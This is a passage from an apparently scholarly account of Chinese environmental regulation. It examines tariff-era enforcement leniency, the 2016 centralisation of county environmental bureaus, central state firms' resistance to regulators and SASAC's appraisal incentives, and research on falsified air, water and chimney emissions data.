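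Du and Li (2023), in *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?*, used each city's 2015 exports to measure its exposure to the tariffs that began in July 2018. After that date, sulphur dioxide in the air rose by 10.3% and PM2.5 by 7.1% in the most exposed quarter of cities, relative to less exposed ones. Falling exports would normally mean less production and cleaner air. In a later version, Du and Li (2025) found that sulphur dioxide first dipped slightly, then rose from about half a year after the tariffs began. They suggest that officials took that long to react.

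The fines are the most direct evidence of weaker enforcement. For each 1% rise in the tariffs a city faced, its total environmental fines fell by about 6.9% and the average fine per case by about 8.5%. The number of cases did not change significantly, so bureaus apparently kept issuing penalties but made them smaller. The cuts were mainly for less serious violations. Du and Li state at one point that bureaus in exposed cities carried out fewer inspections, but their data cover penalties, not inspections.

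The governments of exposed cities also devoted less of their annual reports to the environment. In these cities, plants in industries that the tariffs barely touched increased their sulphur dioxide emissions about as much as plants in targeted industries. This suggests that officials were lenient across the whole city rather than giving exporters special help.

The extra pollution came mostly at night. Du and Li interpret this as secret discharges that lenient officials tolerated. But a plant with the mayor's approval has less need to hide its discharges, so the night-time increase could mean that firms were evading inspectors, or that officials tolerated the discharges only as long as residents did not notice them.

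The clustering of emissions readings just below the legal limit is weaker evidence still. An unusual number of such readings suggests that plants are adjusting their emissions or their data to stay legal. Du and Li reported in 2023 that this clustering grew after the tariffs, and took this as a sign of weaker oversight. In 2025 they reported that it shrank, and argued that firms no longer needed to make these adjustments because officials had stopped caring. The clustering should not count for much if both an increase and a decrease can be read as weaker oversight. The fines and the rise in pollution in untargeted industries are better evidence. Neither shows directly that a mayor ordered officials to ease enforcement, but together they make a deliberate easing likely.

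On the study's evidence, private firms made the most use of the leniency. They increased their emissions most, foreign-funded firms somewhat less, and state firms least. Du and Li suggest that state firms had less reason to save money on pollution control because their profits were steadier and they were less exposed to trade.

Dialogue Earth's *Hard times for China's local environment officials* says that small and medium-sized firms are concentrated at county level and are dirtier and harder to clean up than large ones. In Li and colleagues' data for 2014, state firms made up on average only about 7% of a county's polluting firms, so a county head who cared about jobs and tax had good reason to protect the other 93%. In Zhenjiang, too, collectives got discounts on their pollution charges at least as large as those given to state plants.

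### Whether some leniency made sense

National standards apply to places with very different costs, and county officials may know better than Beijing what a rule will do there. If the cement works in the earlier example were in a remote valley, its dust might do only 15 million yuan of damage a year. If the filters cost 20 million yuan a year to run, enforcing the standard would cost more than it saved. A bureau that let the works off with a warning would be disobeying its instructions, but arguably for good reason.

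Scholars of government also argue for decentralisation in general because local officials can fit policy to local needs. Kostka and Nahm (2017), in *Central–Local Relations*, object that research on China often blames local governments for pollution and assumes that more central control would work better, although few researchers have examined what the central government does.

Parts of the tariff study support this more charitable reading. Officials facing a slump were more lenient on minor breaches but left fines for serious ones largely unchanged. Higher tariffs reduced the chance that a day's air would rate "excellent" on China's index, but did not significantly raise the chance that it would rate below "good". A government that wanted to save jobs while allowing only a modest increase in pollution might have acted in much the same way.

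However, local costs cannot explain why pollution depended on officials' careers. Industrial water pollution rose in a province when its governor's former colleague joined the Standing Committee, although the cost of cleaning up a paper mill there stayed the same. In droughts, when any province might reasonably burn more coal, the governors in Jia's study with such connections burned considerably more than others.

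Officials also can't adjust to local wishes unless residents have some way to express them. In cities more exposed to the tariffs, Du and Li found fewer news articles about smog, but no significant change in how often people searched for the word online. Residents probably did not know that their city had made this trade-off for them. People in the next county, who breathed some of the same smoke, had even less say. Some of the leniency was probably sensible, especially towards small firms in a bad year. But the officials who decided on it had their own careers to protect, and they could leave part of the harm to people they did not govern.

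### Moving the bureaus out of the county's reach

In September 2016, Beijing launched a reform that turned county environmental bureaus into branches of the city bureau. National standards stayed the same, but the city bureau took over the branches' budgets, staffing and assignments, so the county head lost control of them. The city government kept more influence over its own bureau. The province nominates the bureau's head, but the city's Party committee still helps to vet the candidates, and the province must consult it before deciding.

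Provinces were slow to act, and in November 2018 the ministry ordered them to finish by March 2019. Li and colleagues found that about 86% of the country's 2,846 county bureaus had been transferred by the end of 2019. There was reason to doubt the reform would last, because Beijing had centralised drug regulation in 1998 and returned it to local governments by 2008.

Li and colleagues dated each changeover by the day the county bureau put up its new sign, and compared daily air quality in reformed counties with that in counties that did not reform in 2018 or 2019. The air quality index, on which a higher number means dirtier air, was 8.6% lower in the reformed counties fourteen weeks after the change and 25.1% lower after twenty-four weeks. Bureaus became more likely to impose penalties, and county governments bought more environmental equipment and services.

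The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A fall of a quarter in under six months is hard to attribute to a change in who employs the inspectors, because the index also reflects traffic, heating and construction dust. The comparison also relies on the small minority of counties that had not reformed by the end of 2019. A national clean-air campaign targeting 84 cities, which began in June 2018, overlapped with the reform and may explain some of the fall.

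The second evaluation, by Zhu and colleagues, used the emissions that 271 cities reported between 2015 and 2018. They describe pollution as about 3% lower in reformed cities, which understates their own estimate. Pollution fell by about 0.025 on an index from 0 to 1, and the average city seems to have started at only about 0.09, so the typical fall was more than a quarter. For sulphur dioxide alone, they estimate that emissions fell by about 35% of their 2016 level.

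These figures also look too large, partly because of how the reform was dated. Zhu and colleagues counted a city as reformed once its province announced a plan, which for most of the reformed cities in their data was in 2018. According to Li and colleagues, most county bureaus changed hands later. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from something else those provinces were doing, although officials may also have changed their behaviour in anticipation of the reform.

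Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that freeing inspectors from county pressure mattered more to the reform's effect than any extra money or staff. More resources should have led to more cases, but the number of cases did not rise. After the reform, each additional air-pollution penalty was associated with a fall in emissions, whereas before it had made no difference. The case count includes only investigations that ended in a penalty, so it would miss an increase in visits that found nothing.

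Interviews suggest why resources did not improve. Officials in Hebei, the province that reformed first, told local journalists working for Zhu and colleagues that every penalty notice needed a stamp from the city bureau. Getting the stamps took at least a day a week, and sometimes a second trip if the person with the stamp was out. The county branches had also lost their separate legal status, so their decisions could be challenged in court until the Code expressly authorized them to enforce the law.

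The bureau also loses some local knowledge when control moves upwards. Li and colleagues found that the reform reduced pollution more in counties closer to the city government and in those where more people had internet connections. They suggest that a distant city bureau finds it harder to supervise its branches and learn about local conditions, and that better communications help to make up for this.

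The reform is most effective against firms whose influence stops at the county. The owner of the cement works may know the county head well but nobody in the city government. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some large state firms may still influence the higher levels of government that now control the inspectors. They cite research suggesting that these firms may even gain an advantage, because smaller competitors have lost their protection. Linshan's power station belongs to a group whose chair outranks the mayor, and it never depended on the county head.

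## Why central state firms could ignore environmental regulators

Linshan's power station hardly needs the mayor's protection, because the group that owns it answers to Beijing. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) argue that Beijing itself shielded such plants. They call this central protectionism, the counterpart to local protectionism by mayors and county heads. SASAC and other economic agencies rewarded the managers of central state firms for size and profit, which gave the managers reason to neglect environmental rules. Eaton and Kostka also argue that the environmental authorities were too weak to make these firms comply.

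Central and local protection can also overlap. A central firm's refinery may be a city's largest employer, which gives the mayor his own reasons not to enforce environmental rules against it.

### What the violation records contain

Eaton and Kostka compiled a database of 2,370 recorded violations by central state firms and their subsidiaries between 2004 and 2016. They took 2,255 from the web portal of the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese NGO that collects the monthly reports of local environmental bureaus. The rest came from the environment ministry's online list of major cases, a crowd-sourced map of pollution incidents, and searches of newspapers and the web.

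Power generation accounted for 45% of the violations, oil and gas for 17% and steel for 8%. About 60% of the violations concerned air pollution, 26% concerned water, and a tenth were procedural, such as starting a project without an environmental impact assessment. Six firms accounted for 62% of the violations, by Eaton and Kostka's count.

| Central state firm | Industry | Recorded violations, 2004–2016 |
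|---|---|---|
| Guodian | Power generation | 301 |
| Huadian | Power generation | 274 |
| Huaneng | Power generation | 262 |
| Datang | Power generation | 232 |
| Sinopec | Oil and gas | 211 |
| CNPC, including PetroChina | Oil and gas | 181 |
| All other central state firms | Various | 909 |

The typical case was a coal-fired power station that exceeded its limits for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides or soot. Shandong had the most violations of any province, with 255. Of these, 176 were in power generation, where large coal-fired generators had failed to use the required sulphur-cleaning equipment.

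Eaton and Kostka say their data cannot show whether central firms broke the rules more often, or more seriously, than other companies, because the database contains only central firms. The six firms at the top are very large and work in industries that burn a lot of coal and oil, so they would probably lead the list even if they were as careful as everyone else. Eaton and Kostka also assume that powerful firms kept some cases out of the records.

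The count works out at about 180 violations a year, which is small for companies of this size. *Red and Green?* (Leutert and Zhu 2026), a study of the people who run China's central power companies, cites an average of 191 subsidiaries per central group in 2010. With about 120 groups, that makes some 23,000 subsidiaries, and fewer than one recorded violation a year for every hundred of them. The ratio is crude because many subsidiaries are finance companies or research institutes with no emissions to inspect, but a count this low may owe as much to lax recording as to good behaviour.

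The records do show that violations by central firms were widespread, since they come from 30 provinces and regions. To explain the violations, Eaton and Kostka use documents, press reports and more than 190 interviews they conducted between 2010 and 2012 with officials, managers and people in civil society. The interviews were about environmental policy in general, but officials in different places brought up what they called "the central SOE problem" (SOE stands for state-owned enterprise).

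### Rank and the power supply

The group that owns the power station outranks Linshan's environmental bureau, so the bureau has to ask its own superiors to take up any dispute with the station's superiors. Each step up takes time and favours, and the officials at the top may have no interest in one station's sulphur emissions.

Eaton and Kostka say that 54 heads of the roughly 120 central firms held full ministerial rank in 2010. Leutert and Zhu put the leaders of the largest central firms one grade lower, at vice-minister, except for a few who kept a higher rank from an earlier post. Leutert has studied these careers in detail, so the lower grade is more likely to be correct. The difference matters in Beijing because the national environmental agency became a full ministry in 2008. If most company heads were vice-ministers, the environment minister outranked nearly all of them from then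 on, so rank cannot fully explain why the ministry struggled. The difference doesn't matter in Linshan, where the head of the city bureau is several grades below either rank.

An official in an industrial district of Shanxi, a coal province in the north, described to Eaton and Kostka how such an appeal could fail. Central and provincial state firms accounted for 60% of the energy used by the district's larger companies. To meet its energy-saving targets, the district needed savings from the two biggest users, both power companies under a subsidiary of State Grid, the central firm that runs most of the country's transmission network. District officials asked the city, then the province, and finally State Grid's headquarters in Beijing to intervene, without success.

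The officials also worried that if they pushed too hard, the companies might retaliate by cutting the district's electricity. Eaton and Kostka do not report that any company did so, but the possibility may have been enough to deter officials, because a power cut would reduce local output and tax revenue and anger residents. A private cement works can threaten to lay off its workers, but it does not control the district's electricity supply.

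Some managers of central firms also held posts in the local government or Party, which made them colleagues of the officials who were supposed to supervise them. Environmental bureaus were also short of money and staff, and their formal powers did not always help. When Anshan Iron and Steel, a central firm in the north-east, refused to replace substandard coke ovens and dust equipment, the provincial environmental bureau ordered it to stop production. The company ignored the order and ended up on a national blacklist.

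National officials had similar complaints. In *Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary about China's pollution by the journalist Chai Jing, an environment ministry official says he dares not open his mouth "for fear that people will see I have no teeth". An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the national planning agency and one of the government's most powerful bodies, admits that the commission could not control the big oil companies either. The problem therefore went beyond the environment ministry's weakness. Neither body appraised the companies' managers, who had more reason to listen to the agency that did.

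### What SASAC rewarded

From the late 1980s, Beijing built up large state-controlled groups in key industries to compete with the world's biggest companies. Its slogan for them was "go bigger and go stronger". SASAC took over many of these groups in 2003, with a mandate to preserve and increase the value of the state's assets.

SASAC's early appraisal rules were about finance. The stated aim of its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of Central Enterprises* (2006) was to raise returns on capital. Article 2 of the Chinese text defines a firm's performance by its profitability, asset quality, debt risk, growth and management, and does not mention the environment.

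Suppose running the sulphur-removal equipment at Linshan's station costs 30 million yuan a year. If the manager switches it off half the time, the station's profit rises by 15 million yuan, and so does the profit that SASAC sees in the group's accounts. If inspectors notice and fine the station 500,000 yuan, it still keeps about 97% of the saving. The manager can benefit without anyone at SASAC approving of the pollution or even knowing about it.

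SASAC later refined its measure of profit, which did not necessarily help. Until 2010, according to Leutert and Zhu, it counted total profit, which tends to rise with the amount invested and so rewards expansion. It then added economic value added, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used:

economic value added = profit − (capital × cost of capital)

Suppose Linshan's station earns 150 million yuan a year on 4 billion yuan of capital. Measured by total profit, it adds 150 million yuan to the group's result. If the new measure deducts a 5% charge for capital, the station has to earn 200 million yuan to break even, so it subtracts 50 million. This discourages the group from building stations merely to get bigger, but it also makes managers more reluctant to spend on pollution control. Cleaning equipment that cost 200 million yuan earns nothing unless the government subsidises it,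 and the capital charge on it takes another 10 million yuan a year off the group's result.

The evidence that managers responded to these incentives is thinner. A human resources manager at one of the big oil companies told Eaton and Kostka that environmental performance counted for little in promotions. The manager said the company had promoted one official from Tianjin because it thought he controlled costs well, and his energy savings counted mainly because they saved money. In another case, the official in charge got 18 months' probation after 200 tons of a pollutant leaked in Shaanxi province. Eaton and Kostka's only source for this view of promotions is their interview with the manager, held in Beijing in September 2011. They also cite it for their claim that company heads' high rank still frustrated regulators in Beijing. The appraisal rules make their account plausible, but one manager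 in one industry cannot show how much weight the environment had in promotions across more than a hundred firms.

State ownership could also push managers to comply. Senior managers of central firms are Party members who may hope for a government post, and defying national policy could hurt their chances. Eaton and Kostka acknowledge this and cite a study of large state firms that gives it some support. Their argument holds only if managers believed that profit would help their careers more than pollution would harm them, which seems likely for the 2000s but could have changed as the appraisals did.

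### Four confrontations

Eaton and Kostka also describe cases in which officials challenged central firms. Four of these, all between 2013 and 2015, differ mainly in what the officials could threaten the firms with.

In May 2013 an accident at Sinopec's plant in Anqing, a city in Anhui province, released air pollution. Residents complained and posted pictures online. In June the city's environmental bureau fined the plant 90,000 yuan, which a local newspaper described as the first environmental fine in the subsidiary's 40 years. The plant's general manager was himself a city leader, with a seat on the Standing Committee. But the bureau's new chief was a former vice-mayor and had been visiting the provincial bureau and the ministry to win their support. The city put a serving vice-mayor in charge of the dispute. He also contacted the ministry, and Sinopec paid the fine.

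Eaton and Kostka believe that Sinopec would have escaped punishment if the bureau's chief had not been so influential. Most bureau chiefs had much less influence, so other cities could not easily copy Anqing. The fine was also trivial for a company that ranked third by revenue in that year's Fortune Global 500.

PetroChina, the main subsidiary of the state oil company CNPC, was the largest employer and taxpayer in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. An explosion at its plant there killed 11 workers in 2006. In 2014 a benzene leak contaminated the city's water and a series of fires polluted its air. Eaton and Kostka count four serious incidents that year, none of which led to a fine or charges. After a fifth in January 2015, the city's environmental bureau issued a press statement condemning PetroChina and calling on it to apologise to residents. The mayor later said nobody had told him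 beforehand.

The bureau chief may have taken the risk because saying nothing was dangerous too, as two previous chiefs had lost the job within five years for failing to control pollution. The city may also have wanted to press PetroChina to move its refinery to an industrial park outside town, which would have cost about 60 billion yuan that neither side was willing to pay. Eaton and Kostka report no fine or apology after the statement. The bureau could criticize PetroChina publicly without anyone's permission, but the criticism did not oblige the company to do anything.

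A PetroChina subsidiary leaked oil into soil and water for years at the Changqing oil field in Shaanxi. The authorities charged it more than 110 million yuan in pollution fees and ordered it to pay another 850 million in compensation for the damage. The subsidiary refused to pay. A vice-governor of the province tried and failed to settle the dispute between PetroChina and the city government of Yulin. In October 2013, officials persuaded a district court to freeze 22 of the oil field's bank accounts.

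The freeze brought PetroChina back to the negotiations, and the court then released the accounts. A district court is near the bottom of China's judicial system, but its order stopped the company from using its money, which a vice-governor's requests had not done. Eaton and Kostka do not say how much PetroChina eventually paid, so it may still have bargained away most of the 960 million yuan.

In August 2013 the environment ministry announced that it would stop approving new projects by PetroChina and Sinopec because they had missed targets for fitting coal-fired boilers with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. The ministry already controlled these approvals, so it didn't need help from a court or a mayor. The halt also threatened the companies' expansion, which their owner rewarded. Eaton and Kostka don't report how long the halt lasted or whether the companies then fitted the equipment,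 so its effect is unclear.

Economic planners could sometimes act where environmental officials could not. Power companies received a subsidy for electricity from stations that removed sulphur, and some collected it without running the sulphur-removal equipment properly. In 2014 a local planning office in Inner Mongolia caught a Huaneng company doing this, cut its subsidy and fined it 17 million yuan, nearly 190 times what Anqing had fined Sinopec.

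Eaton and Kostka warn that such cases made the news because they were rare. The daily fines introduced in 2015 gave every bureau a stronger penalty, and that year Zibo, a city in Shandong, used them against the aluminium producer Chalco, which ranked eighth in the database. But a bureau still had to choose to fine a company more influential than itself. Since 2019, inspection teams from Beijing have examined central firms directly, which leaves less of that decision to the city.

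### Whether SASAC could make its firms greener

Some scholars have seen SASAC as the best hope for cleaning up central firms because, unlike environmental regulators, it had influence over managers' careers. They reasoned that managers would cut pollution if SASAC rewarded them for it as it had rewarded them for profit. Eaton and Kostka were sceptical, because in 2017 they thought SASAC's green criteria were still too weak to compete with size and profit.

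Leutert and Zhu's history of SASAC's rules shows that the agency began setting environmental criteria for central firms early. In 2007 it told them to cut energy use per unit of industrial output by 20%, and total emissions of major pollutants by 10%, by 2010. Its 2009 appraisal rules gave credit to firms that beat their targets and took points from those that missed them. In 2014 it added a veto, so that a single major breach of environmental or energy rules could deny a firm and its leaders a positive appraisal.

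On official figures, the targets worked. Leutert and Zhu report that central firms beat their energy-saving target for 2006 to 2010, while the country narrowly missed its own. Central firms also beat their target in the next five-year plan. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs record progress on low-carbon development* reported that they used 6.09% less energy per unit of output in 2022 than in 2020. Their target was a 15% cut by 2025, so they were about on schedule after two of the five years, if both figures use the same measure of output.

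These figures come from the firms and the agencies that own or direct them. They are also ratios, which fall when output grows faster than energy use. A group that burns the same amount of coal but produces output worth 6.5% more records a fall of about 6%. Such a target is compatible with the older goal of growth. It is also a poor measure of sulphur and soot pollution. A power station that switches off its sulphur-cleaning equipment saves electricity, so it looks slightly more efficient while polluting far more.

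Huaneng could be appraised well even when individual plants behaved badly. In 2013 SASAC gave the group an award for saving energy and reducing emissions, and its general manager, Cao Peixi, said this work had earned it quite a few extra points. A year later, officials in Inner Mongolia caught one of its companies neglecting its sulphur equipment. The group also had the third-highest count of violations in Eaton and Kostka's database. SASAC scored the group as a whole, so one station's violations could have little effect on the total.

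SASAC was also poorly placed to monitor the groups. Leutert and Zhu report that it had 555 staff positions in 2003 and 636 in 2018. The average number of subsidiaries in a central group rose from 82 in 2003 to 408 in 2016. Leutert and Zhu also find that SASAC's influence over its firms seems to have weakened somewhat. Its director lost his post in 2013 amid a corruption case, and in 2015 a different body drafted the main plan for reforming state firms. In practice, SASAC had to rely on each group to police its own plants, and a group has more reason to report no violations than to look for them.

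Leutert and Zhu's research supports a cautious version of the optimistic view. SASAC could get central firms to meet a numerical target that it measured for each corporate group as a whole and that did not threaten growth. There is less evidence that its appraisals made individual stations obey their discharge limits, which the environmental bureaus had been trying and failing to enforce.

### What the appraisals rewarded by 2026

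SASAC now formally includes environmental criteria in its appraisals. Xinhua's *China calls for more green efforts from central SOEs* (2022) reported that SASAC would supervise firms in categories based on their industry, energy use, emissions of major pollutants and effect on the environment. Leutert and Zhu report that SASAC set energy and carbon targets for the 2022 to 2024 appraisal period for 72 central firms with relatively high energy use and emissions. SASAC would also penalise firms in the annual appraisal for seriously falsifying their environmental data.

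According to a SASAC presentation published by the World Bank, a firm that commits data fraud or misses its targets loses appraisal points, and its chair and chief executive lose part of their bonuses. SASAC says it checks firms in carbon-intensive industries every six months and requires every central firm to have a plan for its green transition, with clear goals and a timetable. SASAC is describing its own system, and it does not say in the presentation how often it has cut bonuses.

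Hove (2026), in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and Decarbonization*, estimates that low-carbon development and the green transition account for around 20% of the appraisal points, whereas in 2006 the definition of performance left them out. Drawing on a 2025 workshop and interviews with organisations that work on the subject, Hove thinks these points have less effect than a 20% share would suggest. The criteria are vague, and firms can score well by doing the easy things first. Officials may also adjust scores to avoid embarrassing the Party and the biggest companies, which always seem to get high ratings.

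Suppose Linshan's group can earn 20 green points out of 100 and already has 17 for its solar farms, published plans and reports. Cleaning up the Linshan station might add half a point. If spending the same money on raising profit would add two points, the group's managers have no reason to choose the station. The 20% weight encourages a firm to cut pollution only to the extent that doing so raises its score.

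The assessment results suggest that scores do not separate the firms much. GMT8 Press' *Central SOEs' 2024 assessment results are released* reported that SASAC gave 50 central firms, about half of those it supervises, an A for 2024 on a scale that runs down to E. State Grid was among them. Hove nevertheless found that managers cared about their environmental scores, mostly because they did not want to rank below a competitor. Local SASACs had not introduced similar criteria, so the managers of a provincial power company had even less reason to worry about environmental scores.

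Growth and profit are still prominent in SASAC's appraisals of central state firms. From 2023 to 2025 the financial part of the appraisal used a formula called "one profit and five ratios", which combines total profit with measures such as return on equity. The Standard's *Outperforming SOEs to get bonus points* reported that SASAC would give extra points to firms that outgrew the national economy. China Services Info's *Central SOEs urged to push upgrading* listed stricter energy-saving retrofits among SASAC's priorities for 2026, along with a long list of new industries to expand.

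Profit may nonetheless be less of an obstacle than it was. Hove's discussions with state firms suggest that many required a return of about 10% on new projects before 2015 and now accept 3% or 4%, as political goals have become more important. But some of those goals also encourage pollution. Electricity shortages hit 20 provinces in 2021, and China's leaders have since insisted that power companies prevent blackouts. Leutert and Zhu report that central power companies have continued to invest in coal-fired capacity to keep the grid stable. If Linshan's manager is told to prevent blackouts above all else, shutting the station for a week to repair its filters would risk his career as well as cost money.

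The Party's personnel system has changed more slowly than SASAC's. Leutert and Zhu searched for rules in which the Party's central organisation department or its Central Committee's General Office explicitly required central firms or their leaders to meet low-carbon goals, and found none. The Party centre issued new environmental appraisals in 2026, but they apply to provinces. The April carbon appraisal, *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法* (2026), which the organisation department coordinates, assesses provincial Party committees and governments on measures that include total carbon emissions and coal consumption. The May appraisal, *美丽中国建设成效考核办法* (2026), covers the environment more widely. Only the August rules on liability for environmental damage, *党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法* (2026), extend to the leaders of state firms, and the authorities are to apply the rules to them by analogy.

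The Linshan station's coal presumably counts towards the province's total, so the governor's appraisal depends partly on a plant that the province does not control. This gives him more reason than before to confront the group, but no new power over it.

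## What regulators can measure, and how the data are falsified

Officials can confront Linshan's power station only over pollution they know about. For years they relied largely on emissions figures that the station calculated from the coal it burned. Instruments in the chimney can measure emissions directly, and the environment ministry has been extending them to large polluters since 2004. The instruments make pollution harder to hide, but they also give plants and officials a reason to tamper with the data.

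### From the chimney to Beijing

The monitor in Linshan's chimney records the concentrations of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot in the gas, and a meter records how much gas flows past. If the monitor reads 100 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre and 3 million cubic metres of gas leave the chimney in an hour, the station has emitted 300 kilograms of sulphur dioxide in that hour. The concentration shows whether the station is within its discharge standard, and the year's total shows whether it is within its tonnage limit.

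Each plant's readings go automatically to a monitoring centre at the local environmental bureau. Since 2013, provinces and cities have had to publish them hour by hour, next to the plant's limit. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which together produced over 75% of China's industrial air and water pollution (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2022, *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*).

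The ministry tries to stop plants from tampering with their monitors. It designates the team that installs each monitor, requires cameras to film the equipment around the clock, and uses software to look for odd patterns in the data. It discusses those patterns with local bureaus every month. The equipment must also be checked on site at least once a month.

When Buntaine and colleagues wrote, however, the local bureau could not fine a plant for a reading above the limit until it had confirmed the breach on site. Before imposing a large fine or a temporary shutdown, it had to issue a warning and then find the plant in violation again on a visit the following month. There was some reason for this caution, since the researchers' checkers accepted as real only 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations collected over eight months of 2020. Some of the false alarms came from instruments that kept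 running after production had stopped. But the rule also left the decision with the bureau. If Linshan's inspectors arrive three days after a bad reading and find the sulphur equipment running, they cannot fine the station.

A separate network of public stations measures the air in cities and the water in rivers. Xinhua's *China reports further improvements in air, water quality in first three quarters* (2025) gave results for 339 cities and 3,641 surface-water sites. According to China Daily's *China has built world's largest environment monitoring network, says minister* (2025), the environment ministry directly oversees more than 33,000 stations of all kinds. The State Council's monitoring regulation, in force since January 2026, distinguishes this public monitoring, which government bodies carry out or organise, from the monitoring companies must do of their own pollution. Public stations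 cannot identify which plant caused a bad reading, but higher officials use the results to judge mayors.

### When cities reported their own air

Until about 2012, each city's environmental bureau collected its own air readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or record lower numbers. Over the next two years, the ministry connected the stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The ministry kept the existing instruments for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), so a sudden jump in reported PM10 on the day of the switch would suggest earlier under-reporting.

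Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for such jumps at 654 stations. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after the switch, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements of airborne particles did not jump, so the air had apparently not become dirtier. The satellite figures are monthly and cannot rule out a change on a particular day, but readings at American consulates in five cities did not jump either.

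Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in those where the air was actually dirtier, but it had no clear link with the share of local officials convicted of corruption.

Cities also seem to have falsified mainly their PM10 data. Beijing then judged a city's air by an index based only on the worst pollutant, which was PM10 more than 90% of the time, so bureaus had little to gain from altering the figures for other pollutants. When the stations became automatic, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

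Automatic reporting made crude under-reporting much harder, but it did not end falsification. *Strategic capture* found that cities with ambitious leaders could still influence the firms that ran their monitoring stations.

### Clean water above the monitoring station

A water station detects only the pollution that flows past it. Suppose Linshan has one paper mill 3 kilometres upstream of its water station and another 3 kilometres downstream. The river improves by the same amount whichever mill the mayor makes clean up, but the city's reading improves only if he chooses the upstream one.

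*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang) compared firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 river monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. The ministry had chosen the sites in the 1990s mainly for the river's depth, width and speed, before the readings mattered to anyone's career, so the two groups of firms should have been alike. But polluting firms just upstream discharged 52% to 57% less organic pollution than those just downstream. They also produced at least 24% less from the same labour, equipment and materials, mostly because they had bought more treatment equipment. This productivity gap disappeared about 5 kilometres from a station and did not exist in industries that polluted little.

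The gap is linked to officials' careers. It was close to zero until 2003, when the ministry set targets for each station and Beijing began to count the readings towards promotion. It was large in cities where the Party secretary was young enough to be promoted, and small and statistically insignificant in the rest. In 2004, upstream firms paid more in pollution charges although they discharged less. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) describes an internal order from a city government in December 2017 that shut a list of polluting firms until the readings at the city's three stations met the national standard.

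The firms reported the emissions figures themselves, but the law barred regulators from using them to punish anyone, which gave firms less reason to lie. He and colleagues found no significant loss of productivity at state firms upstream, which could mean that officials left them alone. But the sample included few state firms, and the researchers warn against making much of the result.

The productivity gap was larger around automatic stations than around stations where technicians took the readings by hand, presumably because officials who could alter the readings had less need to clean up the river. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a new automatic station cut waste-water discharges from upstream counties by 22%.

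Officials made a similar choice between pollutants. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, reports that organic pollution on the Yangtze fell under Beijing's target, but that local officials had little incentive to reduce other pollutants that did more harm and fell outside the target. Polluting businesses also moved upstream, where the rules were looser, and harmed more people downstream.

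### Chimney readings against satellites

Power stations are tempted to falsify the readings from their stack monitors, much as cities were with the old air-monitoring stations. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired stations fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", mainly the crowded and polluted areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

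*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the stack readings with NASA satellite measurements, which neither plants nor officials in China could alter. Reported concentrations at 256 stations in four provinces fell by 13.9% after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. Because a satellite cannot separate one station's sulphur from its neighbours', the researchers narrowed the comparison to 35 relatively isolated stations, each accounting for at least half the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

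| Isolated stations | Change in stack readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All | −36.8% | −18.3% |
| Most of the country (limit of 200) | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions (limit of 50) | −50.9% | +0.4%, not significant |

These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls, so the 50.9% is a fall of about 40%. The satellite decline was about half the stack decline overall, but this does not by itself prove cheating, because the satellite also picked up sulphur from sources that the new limit did not cover. When Karplus and colleagues kept only stations with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, the two measures fell by almost the same amount, about 27%, in most of the country.

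The data from the key regions are more suspicious, because stations there reported the biggest cuts while the satellite readings did not change. Stations in these regions also tended to report that their cleaning equipment was out of order, send no data for an average of 19 days, and then report much better compliance. Elsewhere, reported compliance changed little after such gaps. The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who expected to exceed it had a reason to falsify data.

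However, the evidence for the key regions is thin, with only 190 monthly observations over 33 months, equivalent to about six stations with complete records. Stations may also have shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would produce the same mismatch without anyone altering a reading. And many operators reported their failures. The share of hours within the limit in key regions fell from 100% to about 50% after the deadline, and small heat and power plants controlled by county governments did worst. Falsification was probably common enough to distort the results in the strictest regions, but far from universal.

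### Ways of falsifying data, and the measures against them

People can falsify data before, during or after the measurement. They can swap the sample or change the conditions around the instrument. Chinese media have reported officials spraying water in front of air monitors, though Greenstone and colleagues thought selective reporting and false figures were more common. An operator can also delete high readings or blame them on an equipment fault. Some factories discharge waste when it rains, so they do not need to falsify data. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* says this usually comes to light when residents notice a smell or discoloured water.

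Testing companies sometimes report results without measuring anything. In April 2026, inspectors in Shenzhen found that a company had issued three reports with figures for the moisture in a gas without taking or analysing samples. The Shenzhen bureau's order classified this as fabricating data. The case was small, but polluters hire firms like this one to carry out required tests, and regulators rely on those firms for much of their evidence. A testing company that reports a client's breaches may lose the client. By 2023, Shanghai had penalised 24 testing agencies for falsified data and called in 30 for warnings about irregular work, according to the city's environmental bureau.

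Large central state firms have falsified data too. In September 2025, inspection teams from Beijing gave their findings to three central power groups: Huaneng, Datang and State Power Investment Corporation. Among other failings, they found that some had falsified environmental monitoring data (Li 2025, *Environmental inspection teams release findings*). The announcement did not name the firms responsible or say how many plants were involved, so it is unclear whether head office knew or a few plant managers were protecting their own results. Either way, the totals for Huaneng and Datang in Eaton and Kostka's database may be too low, because records of central firms' violations depend partly on the plants' own monitors.

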